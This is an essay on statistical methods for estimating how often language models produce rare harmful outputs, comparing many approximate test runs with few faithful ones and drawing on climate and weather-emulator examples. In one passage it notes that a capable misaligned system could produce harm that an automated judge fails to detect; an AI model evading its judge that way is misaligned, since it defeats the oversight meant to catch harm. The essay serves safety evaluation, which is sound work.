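# Estimating how often AI systems produce rare harmful outputs: many approximate runs or few faithful ones

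## What is being estimated, and what makes a test cheap or faithful

In a safety evaluation of a language model, someone sends the model a set of queries and counts the harmful answers. Developers run these tests before a release, and outside bodies run them too, partly to estimate how often the model will do harm once the public has it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries and the traffic of deployed models at billions a day. If one answer in a million is harmful, a model that answers a billion queries a day produces about 1,000 harmful answers daily, but a test of 1,000 queries has a 99.9% chance of finding none.

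The obvious way to better estimate how often rare harmful outputs occur is to run more tests, but an evaluator with a fixed budget can afford many runs only by making each one cheaper. This usually means replacing part of the deployed system with a stand-in. A faithful evaluation closely reproduces the deployed system and its conditions, at a high cost per run. An approximate model is any cheaper substitute for part of that setup, such as a simpler simulator, an altered copy of the model, invented queries, or an automated judge.

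A few faithful runs leave a large sampling error, which comes from the limited number of runs and shrinks as more are added. Many approximate runs reduce that error but leave bias, which remains however many runs one makes because the approximation differs from the real system. For example, if an automated judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand and the true rate of harmful outputs is one in a million, the estimate will settle near one in a thousand. Further runs will make the evaluator more confident in that wrong estimate.

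### The rate, the chance of at least one event, and expected harm

Most tests aim at a rate: the share of outputs that are harmful when the model is in use. Two random draws lie behind each output. A user sends one query out of all those that users might send, and the model generates one answer out of all those it might give. Jones and colleagues use the term elicitation probability for the chance that one fixed query produces the behaviour when the model's answer is sampled. Write e(x) for the elicitation probability of query x. The rate is then

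p = average of e(x) over the deployment distribution,

where the deployment distribution is the mix of queries, contexts, tools and sampling settings that the system meets in use.

Very different situations can share one rate. A rate of one in a million could mean that every query carries a one-in-a-million risk, or that one query in a million gets a harmful answer every time. The difference matters for how to spend a budget. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of a test score into a part due to the choice of queries and a part due to the randomness of the answers. With n queries and K answers to each, the variance is

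(query variance + answer variance / K) / n.

If every query is equally risky, the query variance is zero, and asking one query a thousand times is as informative as asking a thousand queries once each. If one query in a million always fails and the rest never do, the answer variance is zero, and repeating a query adds no information. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimated both variances for many pairs of models answering the same questions and found that the answer variance was usually larger. Those questions came from ordinary skill benchmarks, so the finding does not establish how the variance divides for rare harms.

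The chance of at least one harmful output in n uses is a different quantity, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a rate of one in a million and a million uses, the expected number of harmful outputs is one, but the chance of seeing at least one is about 63%, because the count is zero 37% of the time and sometimes two or more. The expected count and the chance are close only when both are small. A footnote in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) equates them in this same case, where the approximation no longer holds. At a billion uses a day, rates of one in a million and one in a hundred million both make at least one harmful output practically certain on any given day, although the expected daily counts are 1,000 and 10. The chance of at least one is therefore a poor way to compare two models in mass use, but it is the right measure when a single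 occurrence would be a catastrophe.

Neither quantity reflects how bad an output is. Expected harm does, because it multiplies the probability of each possible outcome by its severity and adds up the results. Suppose a model gives a mildly harmful answer, of severity 1, once in 10,000 queries and a grave one, of severity 10,000, once in 10 million. The mild answers contribute 0.0001 per query and the grave ones 0.001, so about nine tenths of the expected harm comes from an output a thousand times rarer than the other. A test of 100,000 queries would show about ten mild cases and, with 99% probability, no grave ones. It would give a decent estimate of the rate of harmful outputs but miss most of the expected harm.

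### The parts of a test that can be approximated

An evaluator can economise on five parts of a test, and on each one separately.

| Part | A cheap stand-in | What the faithful version costs |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A smaller or altered copy | Every run consumes the computing time of the full deployed system, with its filters and instructions in place. |
| Queries | A benchmark, or prompts written by another model | The evaluator needs real user traffic, and the permission and privacy safeguards to use it. |
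| Sampled answers | One answer per query, or a probability computed for one fixed answer | The evaluator must generate full answers at deployment settings, thousands of times per query if harm is rare. |
| Environment | Simulated tools and simulated users | Someone must supply working software, accounts and people, and bear the damage if a run goes wrong. |
| Judge | A small classifier or a language model | Qualified people must read every output, and long ones take them a long time. |

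Most tests mix the two columns, so calling a test faithful makes little sense without saying which part is. Jones and colleagues, for instance, avoid sampling answers in most of their experiments because estimating a probability by repeated sampling is "naively expensive". They instead compute the probability the model assigns to one particular harmful text, which takes a single pass through the model. They concede that this probability may not reflect how likely the model is to give useful instructions in some other wording.

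The judge can introduce error even when the rest of the test is faithful. Angell and colleagues use a judge that grades each answer to a harmful request on a five-step scale from 0 to 1, and they count 0.75 or more as harmful. This threshold is part of the definition of the event, so changing it changes the rate. They also note that automated judges make mistakes, that a capable enough misaligned system could produce harm the judge fails to detect, and that better judges would cost more per answer. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, avoid the problem by estimating how often the model's next token is a given one. A program can check this exactly, but the event is not itself harmful.

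### Sampled answers and likeliest answers

How the answers are sampled can decide the result. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software divides the scores by a number called the temperature and converts them into probabilities. At temperature 1, the software draws each token with the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the more likely tokens, and at temperature 0, also known as greedy sampling, the software always takes the most likely one.

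Suppose the first token determines whether the model refuses a dangerous request, and the model assigns a 99.9% probability to refusing and 0.1% to complying. Under greedy sampling it refuses every time, however often the evaluator repeats the query. At temperature 1 it complies about once in a thousand attempts, so if a million users send that request, about 1,000 of them get a compliant answer. Angell and colleagues found this pattern in real models, which refused many requests under greedy sampling but complied with them at least once in 10,000 sampled answers.

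Testing at temperature 0 removes sampling noise but changes the quantity being estimated. Miller gives the example of a true/false test on which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly across questions between one third and one. The expected score is 2/3 at temperature 1 but 3/4 at temperature 0, because greedy sampling turns every question with better than even odds into a certain success. The variance between questions also rises about fivefold. For rare harms, greedy sampling reduces every small elicitation probability to zero, so the test understates the risk. Wang makes the general point that averaging over several sampled answers reduces noise without changing the mean, whereas lowering the temperature changes the mean.

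The faithful temperature is whatever the deployed product uses, which need not be 1. For a product that decodes greedily, a greedy test is the right one. Wu and Hilton deliberately use temperature 0, which makes their model deterministic. Only the input is random, so their probability averages over the draw of the input, while the rate defined above also averages over the draw of the output.

### Counting events

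The simplest estimate of the rate is the number of harmful outputs divided by the number of runs. With n runs and a true rate of p, its relative error is about 1/√(np). In the lecture slides *Monte Carlo*, Owen (2018) derives this from the variance of a count. Since np is the expected number of harmful outputs, the precision depends on how many of them the test catches and hardly at all on how many runs that takes. At a rate of one in a thousand, 10,000 runs yield about ten harmful outputs and a relative error of roughly 32%. Reducing the error to 10% takes about 100 harmful outputs, and therefore 100/p runs, which is 100,000 at this rate and 100 million at a rate of one in a million.

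An estimate based on a handful of events can be far off, as one of Owen's examples shows. He simulates a software project of ten tasks with random durations, which lasts 18 days on average, to estimate the probability that it takes more than 70 days. Ten thousand plain simulations produced two such overruns, an estimate of 2 in 10,000. A far more precise method later put the probability at 3.2 in 100,000, so the plain estimate was, by chance, about six times too high.

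Relative error is the natural measure for rare events because absolute error makes bad estimates look good. An evaluator who runs no tests and reports a rate of zero is off by only p, the true rate. An estimate from counting harmful outputs in n runs has a typical absolute error of √(p/n), which is larger than p until n exceeds 1/p. Judged by absolute error, reporting zero for a one-in-a-million event is therefore better than counting with fewer than a million runs.

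The formula also assumes independent runs. Miller's clearest counterexample is DROP, a reading test with several questions on each passage, where the correct standard error was three times the one computed as if the questions were independent. The same mistake is easy to make with a safety test made up of ten harmful requests, each reworded a hundred ways.

### Reading a test that found nothing

Often the count is zero, and then 1/√(np) can't be used because p is unknown. The rule of three instead gives an upper 95% confidence limit of about 3/n for the rate, where n is the number of independent runs. The chance of seeing no events at rate p is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is close to 3/n, so any higher rate would have produced an event at least 95% of the time.

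A clean test of 1,000 queries therefore supports the claim that the rate is below 0.3%. At a rate of 0.3%, a model that answers a billion queries a day would produce three million harmful outputs daily. An evaluator needs three million clean runs to support a limit of one in a million. Wu and Hilton observe that the average of n samples is nearly always zero when the probability is far below 1/n, so it cannot distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰.

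The limit accounts only for sampling error. It applies to the queries, settings and judge that the evaluator used. If the judge misses half of all harmful outputs, the limit on the true rate doubles to 6/n.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling is a way to get more events out of the same number of runs. The evaluator draws from another distribution, the proposal, in which the event is common, and then weights each draw to recover the probability under the real one. Fix a query. Let P(a) be the probability that the deployed model gives answer a, let Q(a) be the probability of a under the proposal, and let h(a) be 1 if a is harmful and 0 if not. Then

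Σ P(a) h(a) = Σ Q(a) × [P(a)/Q(a)] × h(a).

The left side is the elicitation probability. The right side is the same sum with each term multiplied and divided by Q(a), which makes it an average over draws from the proposal. The evaluator samples n answers from the proposal, adds up the weights P(a)/Q(a) of the harmful ones and divides by n. The estimate is unbiased as long as the proposal gives some probability to every harmful answer the real model can produce. Wu and Hilton apply the same identity to queries instead of answers.

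The model in the earlier example complies once in a thousand attempts. If complying is a single possible answer, and a proposal gives that answer half the time, each compliant draw has the weight 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. About 50 of 100 draws comply, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002 / 100 = 0.001, the right rate, with a relative error of 10%. Plain counting needs about 100,000 runs for that precision.

Real answers are long texts, each with its own ratio P(a)/Q(a), and a few large weights can swamp the rest. The usual check is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that would give about the same precision:

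effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw².

If 99 draws have weight 1 and one has weight 99, the formula gives 198²/9,900, or about 4, so the 100 draws are about as informative as four equally weighted ones. In the software project, Owen's first proposal made all ten tasks four times longer on average, and 10,000 runs had an effective sample size of 4.9, with 43% of the total weight on one run. He then lengthened only the four tasks that determine the finishing date and raised the number of runs to 200,000. The effective sample size rose to about 7,470, the relative error fell to about 1%, and the variance was about 1,200 times smaller than plain sampling would have given.

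A high effective sample size is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because the formula depends only on the weights and not on the event. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) gives the example of a proposal identical to the real distribution. All weights equal 1, so the effective sample size equals the number of draws however rare the event is, while the relative error grows without limit as the event gets rarer. The formula can also give too low a number. In the 100-draw example above it gives about 50, although those draws estimate the rate as precisely as 100,000 plain ones. Elvira and colleagues suggest including the quantity of interest in the weights, which for a harmful-output rate means computing the effective sample size from the harmful draws alone. Under plain sampling, this equals the number of harmful draws, which determines the error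 of a simple count.

Whichever version of the formula is used, the estimate leaves out any kind of harm that the proposal never produced. Owen shows this with two independent normal variables and the chance that the larger of them exceeds 6. An automatic procedure for tuning the proposal concentrated on cases where one of the variables is large, missed those where the other is, and gave about half the true probability. Drawing some of the samples from the real distribution is a partial safeguard. If a tenth of them come from there, no weight can exceed 10 and the missed events can appear, though within that tenth they are as rare as in the real distribution.

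## A worked comparison under one fixed budget

The mean squared error combines bias and sampling error in one number. It is the average squared distance between the estimate and the true rate over many imagined repetitions of the whole test. Let p be the true rate, p̂ the estimate from one test, and m the average of p̂ over the repetitions. The error of one test has two parts,

p̂ − p = (p̂ − m) + (m − p).

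Squaring this gives the square of each part plus twice their product. The bias, m − p, is the same in every repetition, while p̂ − m averages to zero, so the product averages to zero as well. This leaves

mean squared error = (m − p)² + variance of p̂.

For a test that counts harmful outputs in n runs of an approximate model with its own rate q, the formula becomes

(q − p)² + q(1 − q)/n.

A faithful test has q = p, which removes the bias, so its mean squared error is the variance of a single run divided by the number of runs. *Survey of Multifidelity Methods in Uncertainty Propagation, Inference, and Optimization* (Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger, 2018) gives the same formula for engineering simulations. *Patterns of Scalable Bayesian Inference* (2016) points out that a biased method with low variance can still have a smaller mean squared error.

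### 10,000 faithful runs or 10 million approximate ones

In an invented example, the true rate of harmful outputs is 1 in 100,000, and the budget covers either 10,000 faithful runs or 10 million approximate ones. The faithful runs produce 0.1 harmful outputs on average. About 90% of the time they produce none, and the estimate is zero. Otherwise, the estimate is at least 1 in 10,000, which is ten times the true rate.

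If the approximation doubles the rate, its 10 million runs yield about 200 harmful outputs, and the estimate is close to 2 in 100,000. We can compare the tests by their relative error, which is the root mean squared error divided by the true rate. For the faithful test, this is 1/√(np), or about 3.2. For the approximation, the bias contributes 1 and the sampling error 0.14, which combine to √(1² + 0.14²), or about 1.0.

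A faithful test would need about 100,000 runs to match that score, ten times what the budget allows. As long as bias dominates the approximation's error, the break-even number of faithful runs is close to 1/(pb²), where p is the true rate and b is the bias as a fraction of p. The break-even number is about 380,000 if the approximation's estimate is 1.5 times the true rate, and about 1,200 if it is 10 times the true rate. With 10,000 runs, the faithful test scores better once the approximation's estimate is more than about 4.2 times the true rate.

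This calculation is hard to use because b is unknown. Peherstorfer and colleagues warn that replacing a faithful model entirely with an approximate one leaves an error of "typically unknown" size, and they survey ways to correct the approximate model with a few faithful runs. *Model complexity versus ensemble size* (Ferro, Jupp and colleagues, 2012) describes the same gap in climate prediction, where information about the effect of more runs is often available but information about the effect of a more complex model is much rarer. In the invented example, the evaluator would need to see harmful outputs in faithful runs to learn that the approximation doubles the rate, but 10,000 faithful runs usually contain none.

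### Why an approximation that never fails gets a good score

Suppose the approximation can never produce a harmful output, perhaps because it lacks the tool needed to cause the harm. All 10 million runs are clean, so the estimate is zero and the relative error is 1. That is lower than the faithful test's error and nearly the same as the error of the approximation that doubles the rate. Reporting zero without running any tests would give the same score. Absolute error ranks the methods in the same order, because relative error just divides each absolute error by the same true rate.

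An estimate can't fall below zero, so the relative error of an underestimate is at most 1, while that of an overestimate has no upper limit. An approximation that halves the rate scores about 0.5 and one that doubles it scores about 1.0, although both are off by a factor of two and the underestimate is usually the more dangerous mistake. For the faithful test, about nine tenths of the mean squared error comes from the one test in ten that finds a harmful output.

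Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, require more directly that the estimate lie within a chosen fraction of the true rate with high probability. An estimate of zero always fails, since it is off by 100%. With a tolerance of 50%, the approximation that doubles the rate also fails almost every time. If the evaluator accepts estimates within a factor of three in either direction, that approximation practically always passes, while the faithful test and the approximation in which the system never fails still never pass. For most purposes this ranking is more sensible than the one from mean squared error. Wu and Hilton address the same problem with a score that penalises underestimates more heavily.

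### Upper limits from the two tests

An evaluator who doesn't know the true rate can't compute any of these scores, and has only the counts and the limits calculated from them. After 10,000 clean faithful runs, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in 10,000, which is correct but 30 times the true rate. After 10 million clean runs of the approximation that never fails, the limit is 3 in 10 million, which is false because it is about 33 times below the true rate. To the evaluator, the false limit looks like the stronger result because it is a thousand times lower.

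| Test | Harmful outputs expected | Relative error | 95% upper limit, per 100,000 runs | Is the true rate (1 per 100,000) below the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful, 10,000 runs | 0.1 | 3.2 | 30, if it finds none | Yes |
| Approximation that doubles the rate | 200 | 1.0 | about 2.2 | Yes |
| Approximation that halves the rate | 50 | 0.5 | about 0.63 | No |
| Approximation that never fails | 0 | 1.0 | 0.03 | No |

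An approximation can sometimes produce harmful outputs and still give a false limit. If it produced them at a hundredth of the true rate, 10 million runs would contain one on average, and none 37% of the time. The rule of three works best when the runs are the real thing. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who report no complications in a series of operations, which are by definition a faithful test.

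Even a correct limit can mislead when someone uses it as an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes how Smith's newborn daughter became the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she was ill depended on the test's false-positive rate, which the rule of three puts at no more than 3 in 13,000. Using that limit as the rate gives a chance of just under 2%, while using the paper's best estimate, 1 in 14,000, gives about 5%. An evaluator who assumes the highest plausible false-alarm rate for an automated judge will likewise underestimate the chance that its flags are correct, and dismiss too many of them.

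Winkler and colleagues prefer to use Bayes' rule to combine the clean test with the analyst's prior belief. When a test finds nothing, the estimate depends heavily on that prior. If the evaluator in the invented example starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, 10,000 clean runs give a best estimate of about 1 in 10,000, which is ten times the true rate. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice that is supposed to be neutral, gives half that, or five times the true rate. Both priors put half their weight on rates above 50%, which nobody believes about a rare event.

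An informed prior can do much better. Winkler and colleagues give the example of a new contrast agent for X-rays that caused no serious reaction in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%. Starting from the older agent's known risk of 0.15%, Winkler and colleagues arrive at 0.11%. Most of the improvement comes from assuming that the new agent resembles the old one. An evaluator who starts from the record of a model's predecessor makes the same kind of assumption.

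### When severe outputs carry most of the harm

The scores and limits above ignore severity. *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods* (Chaudhuri and Willcox, 2026) makes the same criticism of the failure probabilities that engineers use.

If both the mild and grave answers in the earlier example were ten times as common, ordinary harms of severity 1 would occur once in 1,000 runs and severe harms of severity 10,000 once in a million. Expected harm would rise to 0.011 per run, and severe harms would still account for 91% of it. A faithful test of 100,000 runs would find about 100 ordinary harms and have roughly a 10% chance of finding a severe one. If it finds no severe harms, the estimate of expected harm is 0.001, 11 times too low. If it finds one, the estimate is (100 + 10,000)/100,000 = 0.101, about nine times too high.

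In the nine tests out of ten that produce no severe harm, the usual error bar is far too small. The analyst computes a standard error of about 0.0001 from the sample and reports 0.001, give or take 10%, but the method's actual standard error is about 0.03, roughly 300 times larger. Reducing it to 10% of the expected harm would take about 83 million runs.

Differences in severity also make an approximation harder to check. An approximate model might reproduce the ordinary harms exactly but produce severe ones half as often. Its overall rate of harmful outputs would then be 1,000.5 per million runs, against 1,001 for the real system. The budget allows too few runs to detect that difference, yet the approximate model would understate expected harm by 45%.

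Chaudhuri and Willcox describe measures that take severity into account, such as conditional value-at-risk, which is the average severity among a chosen worst share of outcomes. In this example, the worst thousandth of runs has an average severity of about 11, although 999 of every 1,000 harmful outputs have severity 1. The measure reflects the severe class, but estimating it depends on the same rare events.

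### Heavy-tailed severity

Real harms rarely fall into two classes. Severity that spans many orders of magnitude is often modeled with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a harmful output is worse than x is (θ/x)^α. The parameter θ is the smallest severity, and the tail exponent α determines how quickly worse outcomes become rarer.

If severity is divided into bands, each ten times worse than the one below, outcomes in each band are 10^α times rarer than in the band below. The band's contribution to expected harm therefore changes by a factor of 10^(1−α). With α = 1.5, each band adds about a third as much as the one below, and the mean is finite. With α = 1, every band adds the same amount, and with α = 0.7, each adds twice as much as the one below, so in both cases the mean is infinite. The variance is infinite whenever α is 2 or less, and then the usual standard error does not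 estimate a stable quantity. An analyst can still compute one, because any sample has a finite variance, but it tends to jump whenever a new extreme value arrives.

Averages of such values converge slowly. With a finite variance, cutting the error to a tenth takes about 100 times as many observations. For an exponent α between 1 and 2, a scaling law in Taleb (2018), *How Much Data Do You Need?*, implies that the error shrinks only in proportion to n^−(1−1/α), where n is the number of observations. Cutting the error to a tenth then takes 1,000 times as many observations at α = 1.5, and more than 100 million times as many at α = 1.14, the exponent Taleb associates with the 80/20 rule.

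Taleb's sample sizes need to be read with care. He uses an approximation to calculate that a Pareto variable with an exponent of 3 needs 543 observations to match the precision of 30 Gaussian ones. By his criterion, which compares average absolute errors, 114 are enough, because the variable's finite variance guarantees that precision. He uses the same approximation to calculate that the 80/20 case needs over a billion times more observations than a Gaussian.

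The slow convergence comes from single large observations. According to *Theory of Financial Risk*, the largest of N values grows roughly as N^(1/α). When α is below 2, this is faster than √N, the rate at which random scatter in a sum normally grows. When α is below 1, it is faster than N, and one observation can make up much of the total however large the sample. *Pareto models for risk management* (2019) describes a related check, the ratio of the largest loss to the sum of all losses, which tends to zero as the sample grows only if the mean is finite.

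The same work gives the share of total loss that comes from the worst fraction f of cases as f^((α−1)/α). At α = 1.14, the worst 1% of harmful outputs would account for about 57% of all harm, and the worst millionth for about 18%. A collection of 100,000 harmful outputs has only a 10% chance of containing one from that worst millionth.

It is unclear whether the harms of language models follow such a distribution. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, collect published estimates of tail exponents from other fields. These run from 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses and nuclear accidents, from 0.7 to 1.2 for operational losses at banks, and from 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquakes. Cyber losses are probably the closest to the losses a misused model could cause, and their exponents imply an infinite mean.

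One objection is that no real loss can be infinite, since there is only so much money to lose. Chen and Wang accept this but warn that putting a ceiling on losses can give varying or misleading answers. With an exponent of 0.7 and a smallest severity of 1, a ceiling of a million gives an average severity of about 208, and a ceiling of a billion gives about 1,670, so the estimate of expected harm depends largely on the assumed ceiling.

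A small test also cannot establish the exponent. The standard Hill estimator uses only the largest observations, and Chen and Wang suggest using roughly the top 1% to 5% of the sample. In a test that found 100 harmful outputs, the estimator would use only about one to five of them.

### What an analyst can do

The simplest remedy is to report severity classes separately. In the two-class example, the analyst would report about 100 ordinary harms in 100,000 runs, with a relative error of 10%, and no severe ones. Readers can then see that the test measured the first class but provided little information about the second. But separate reporting adds no data, so two models with no severe harms in their tests look identical even if one is a hundred times more dangerous than the other. Someone also has to decide where each class begins and how bad it is, and if the top class has no upper limit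 on severity, it still contains the heavy tail.

Even if a test finds no severe harms, it can set an upper limit on their rate. After 100,000 runs with no severe harms, the rate is below 3 in 100,000, so at severity 10,000 they contribute at most 0.3 to expected harm per run. That limit is 30 times their true contribution, and far too loose to show that the system is safe. If severity has no maximum, even a very tight limit on the rate does not limit expected harm.

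The analyst can also recompute the estimate without its largest observation. When the test has caught one severe harm, this lowers the estimate from 0.101 to 0.001, showing that a single output determined the result. The analyst still can't tell which figure to believe, and both are wrong by about a factor of ten. In the nine out of ten tests that caught no severe harm, the largest observation has severity 1, and removing it changes the estimate by only 1%, so the estimate passes the check even though it is 11 times too low.

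## Climate and weather risk: simple models run many times

How high a city should build a levee against rising seas depends on floods with a chance of around one in a thousand per year. Planners rely on computer simulations of ice, ocean and atmosphere, which range from crude and fast to detailed and extremely slow. *Why simpler computer simulation models can be epistemically better for informing decisions* (Helgeson, Srikrishnan and colleagues, 2019 draft; published in *Philosophy of Science* in 2021) argues that crude simulations can inform such decisions better than detailed ones.

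### Why the number of runs matters

They argue that a decision about risk requires a list of possible outcomes, with the probability of each and the damage it would do. Extreme outcomes do the most damage, so small changes in their probability can change the decision. But nobody knows the right values for a simulation's adjustable parameters, and perhaps only a few combinations of values lead to an extreme. To estimate the probability of an extreme, scientists have to run the model with many combinations, first over the past and then over the future.

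The runs over the past calibrate the model by showing which combinations of parameter values fit the historical data. Hand tuning tries fewer than about a hundred combinations and settles on the best one. Precalibration tries hundreds or thousands and sorts them into plausible and implausible. Markov chain Monte Carlo, which can take millions of runs, assigns a probability to every combination and is the only one of the three methods that leads to projections with probabilities. The projections typically take thousands more runs.

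The maximum number of runs is the computing budget divided by the time per run. Helgeson and colleagues compare four models used to study the Antarctic ice sheet. The run times are for a 240,000-year simulation, which is long enough to use data on ancient climates.

| Model | What it represents | Time per run | Runs in 240 processor-hours | Runs in 400,000 processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIS | The ice sheet as half a spheroid on a cone of land | 0.06 seconds | 14.4 million | 24 billion |
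| BRICK | A slightly larger DAIS, with equally simple models of temperature, oceans and other ice | 6 seconds | 144,000 | 240 million |
| PSU3D | Ice flow and collapsing ice cliffs on a 10 km grid | 17 days | None | 960 |
| CESM | The global atmosphere, ocean, land and sea ice | 3,800 years | None | None |

The smaller budget, ten days on one processor, is enough to calibrate DAIS by Markov chain Monte Carlo and BRICK by precalibration. The larger budget, a routine supercomputer allocation in 2019, is enough to calibrate BRICK by Markov chain Monte Carlo and barely enough to precalibrate PSU3D. Projections may cover only a century or two and take about a thousandth as much computing. Even so, the larger budget would allow only about 12 projections with CESM, far too few to estimate the chance of a rare outcome.

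Helgeson and colleagues claim that a simple model can be epistemically better for a particular decision, meaning that it provides more of the knowledge the decision needs. They accept that complex models may behave more like the real climate, and they leave open how much complexity is right in a given case.

A faster model is more than a convenience when the budget is fixed, because it gives researchers a fuller picture of the uncertainty. If the study design is fixed instead, the benefit is only the practical one of saving computing time.

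### When the simple model omits a process

The main objection is that a simple model may leave out the process that produces the extreme event. Trying every parameter value does not remove the resulting bias.

The paper's example shows how much an omission can matter. Wong and others used a basic version of BRICK to find the most economical height for one of New Orleans's five levee rings, assuming high greenhouse gas emissions. They then tested that height with a version that adds "fast dynamics", a poorly understood mechanism of ice-sheet retreat. The annual chance of flooding rose from 8 in 10,000 to 13 in 10,000, so if the mechanism is real, the basic version understates the chance by almost 40%. The extra risk adds $175 million to the expected damage by 2100, and a levee 25 centimetres higher would save an estimated $53 million after its cost.

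Helgeson and colleagues see this case as a reason to use simple models, because BRICK is fast enough to repeat the whole analysis with a different structure. This is the closest they come to answering the objection, which they don't discuss directly. They also suggest adding parameters for the mismatch between model and reality, and they value complex models for widening the range of structures that scientists can explore.

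I think the reply works for a mechanism that someone has already identified and can express in simple form. But the work cited for fast dynamics includes a study with PSU3D, one of the slow models. Scientists who had run only the basic version of BRICK would have had little reason to add fast dynamics to it.

### Thousands of weather forecasts at once

Weather forecasting allows a more direct test, because the real outcome arrives within days. A conventional forecasting model solves physical equations. A machine-learned emulator instead learns from past weather how the atmosphere changes over the next few hours, and repeats that step to look further ahead. The usual training data are ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. Emulators run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than the best conventional models, according to Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues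 (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*

Forecasters run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions and use the share of runs with a given outcome as its probability. A set of these runs is called an ensemble, and conventional ensembles have about 50 members. In *Huge Ensembles Part II*, Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2024) produced a 7,424-member ensemble for each of the 92 days of summer 2023, the hottest on record. They trained 29 copies of an emulator from scratch and ran each from 256 different starting states. The forecasts cover about 28,000 simulated years in total and took 18,432 GPU-hours, or just over a minute and a half on one GPU for each 15-day forecast.

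The size of the ensemble came from a calculation. If the forecasts follow a normal distribution, the most extreme of about 7,000 members will lie, on average, four standard deviations from the mean. Reaching five would take around a million members.

The extra members mainly improved the estimates for extremes. In forecasts made ten days before one hot day in Shreveport, Louisiana, 10 members of a 58-member ensemble from the same emulator exceeded the threshold for extreme heat, a probability of 17% (95% confidence interval 8.6% to 28%). In the large ensemble, 1,340 members exceeded it, a probability of 18% (17.1% to 18.9%). Across the whole summer, a score for the full range of temperatures improved by less than 5%, while a score for the part above the extreme threshold improved by about 20%. The second score counts only cases in which the extreme occurred, so a model that exaggerates extremes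 can score well on it, but Mahesh and colleagues found no sign of such exaggeration in their other checks.

The narrow interval covers only sampling error. So does their finding that estimating a one-in-a-thousand extreme of average land temperature without bias takes about 7,000 members, or 3,000 using statistical theory about extremes. They compared these estimates with the full ensemble as the truth, so any bias in the emulator itself is on both sides and cancels out.

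Mahesh and colleagues also compared the large ensemble with the physics-based ensemble from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). In 3.5% of warmer-than-average cases, the actual temperature was higher than in any member of ECMWF's ensemble. The large ensemble had a warm enough member in the vast majority of those cases. This is a weak test, because the large ensemble's 7,424 members would cover a wider range than ECMWF's 50 even if both models were equally good.

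If the actual temperature were one more draw from the same distribution as the large ensemble's 7,424 members, it would exceed them all, and so count as a miss, once in 7,425 cases (about 0.013%), and at most about twice as often among warm cases. But the large ensemble missed 0.32% of cases that ECMWF's ensemble captured, so its misses are at least ten times too common. Bias probably explains most of them. Mahesh and colleagues suggest that the ensemble's average may be off in these cases.

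### An emulator trained without the strongest cyclones

Sun and colleagues tested whether an emulator can forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. They removed every snapshot from the 1979 to 2015 ERA5 data in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), because stronger tropical cyclones have lower pressure at their centres. This took out about a quarter of the data and roughly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. For comparison, they made a dataset of the same size that kept all the strong cyclones and left out other snapshots at random.

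They trained five copies of an emulator called FourCastNet on each dataset. Each copy then forecast 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, starting from 51 slightly different states. In ERA5, which understates the strength of cyclones, Category 5 corresponds to a pressure below 970 hPa.

The copies whose training data included strong cyclones forecast the drop in pressure fairly well, though they made the storms somewhat too weak. The copies trained without strong cyclones forecast pressures that barely fell below 980 hPa. If a forecast began when the storm was already stronger than any in their training data, these copies predicted that it would weaken. None of their thousands of forecasts reached the lowest pressures that occurred. A few reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

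Hurricane Lee became a Category 5 storm in 2023, but all 255 forecasts from these copies kept its central pressure above 980 hPa. An analyst who treated the forecasts as independent would use the rule of three to put the chance of a Category 5 storm below about 1.2%. With 7,424 forecasts of the same kind, the limit would fall to 0.04%.

The usual measures of accuracy did not reveal the problem. The copies without strong cyclones did about as well as the others at forecasting global weather, cyclone tracks and the strength of Category 1 and 2 storms.

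The emulator did better when its training data contained strong cyclones from another ocean. When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic, the emulator still had some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms in that ocean, and many forecast pressures were well below 970 hPa. The training data always included storms from outside the tropics, which can have equally low pressure, but these did not help. Sun and colleagues attribute this to a difference in mechanism, since tropical cyclones draw their energy from the heat that condensing water releases, while storms at higher latitudes draw theirs from temperature contrasts in the atmosphere.

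Sun and colleagues therefore warn that huge ensembles from emulators may provide little information about events rarer and stronger than those in the training data. The historical record is a small sample of the weather the climate can produce. If it lacks the strongest storms by chance, training turns that sampling error into a bias in the emulator.

### Newer results on rain, heat and wind

*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, supports this account but also shows that emulators can forecast some unprecedented events. In April 2024, a storm brought 60 mm of rain in 12 hours to the area around Dubai, where the maximum in the training data was 33 mm. Two emulators, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. The training data contained similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere that brought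 at least as much rain. When the researchers capped the rain from those storms at 30 mm and trained GraphCast further on the altered data, its forecast for Dubai dropped to just over 30 mm.

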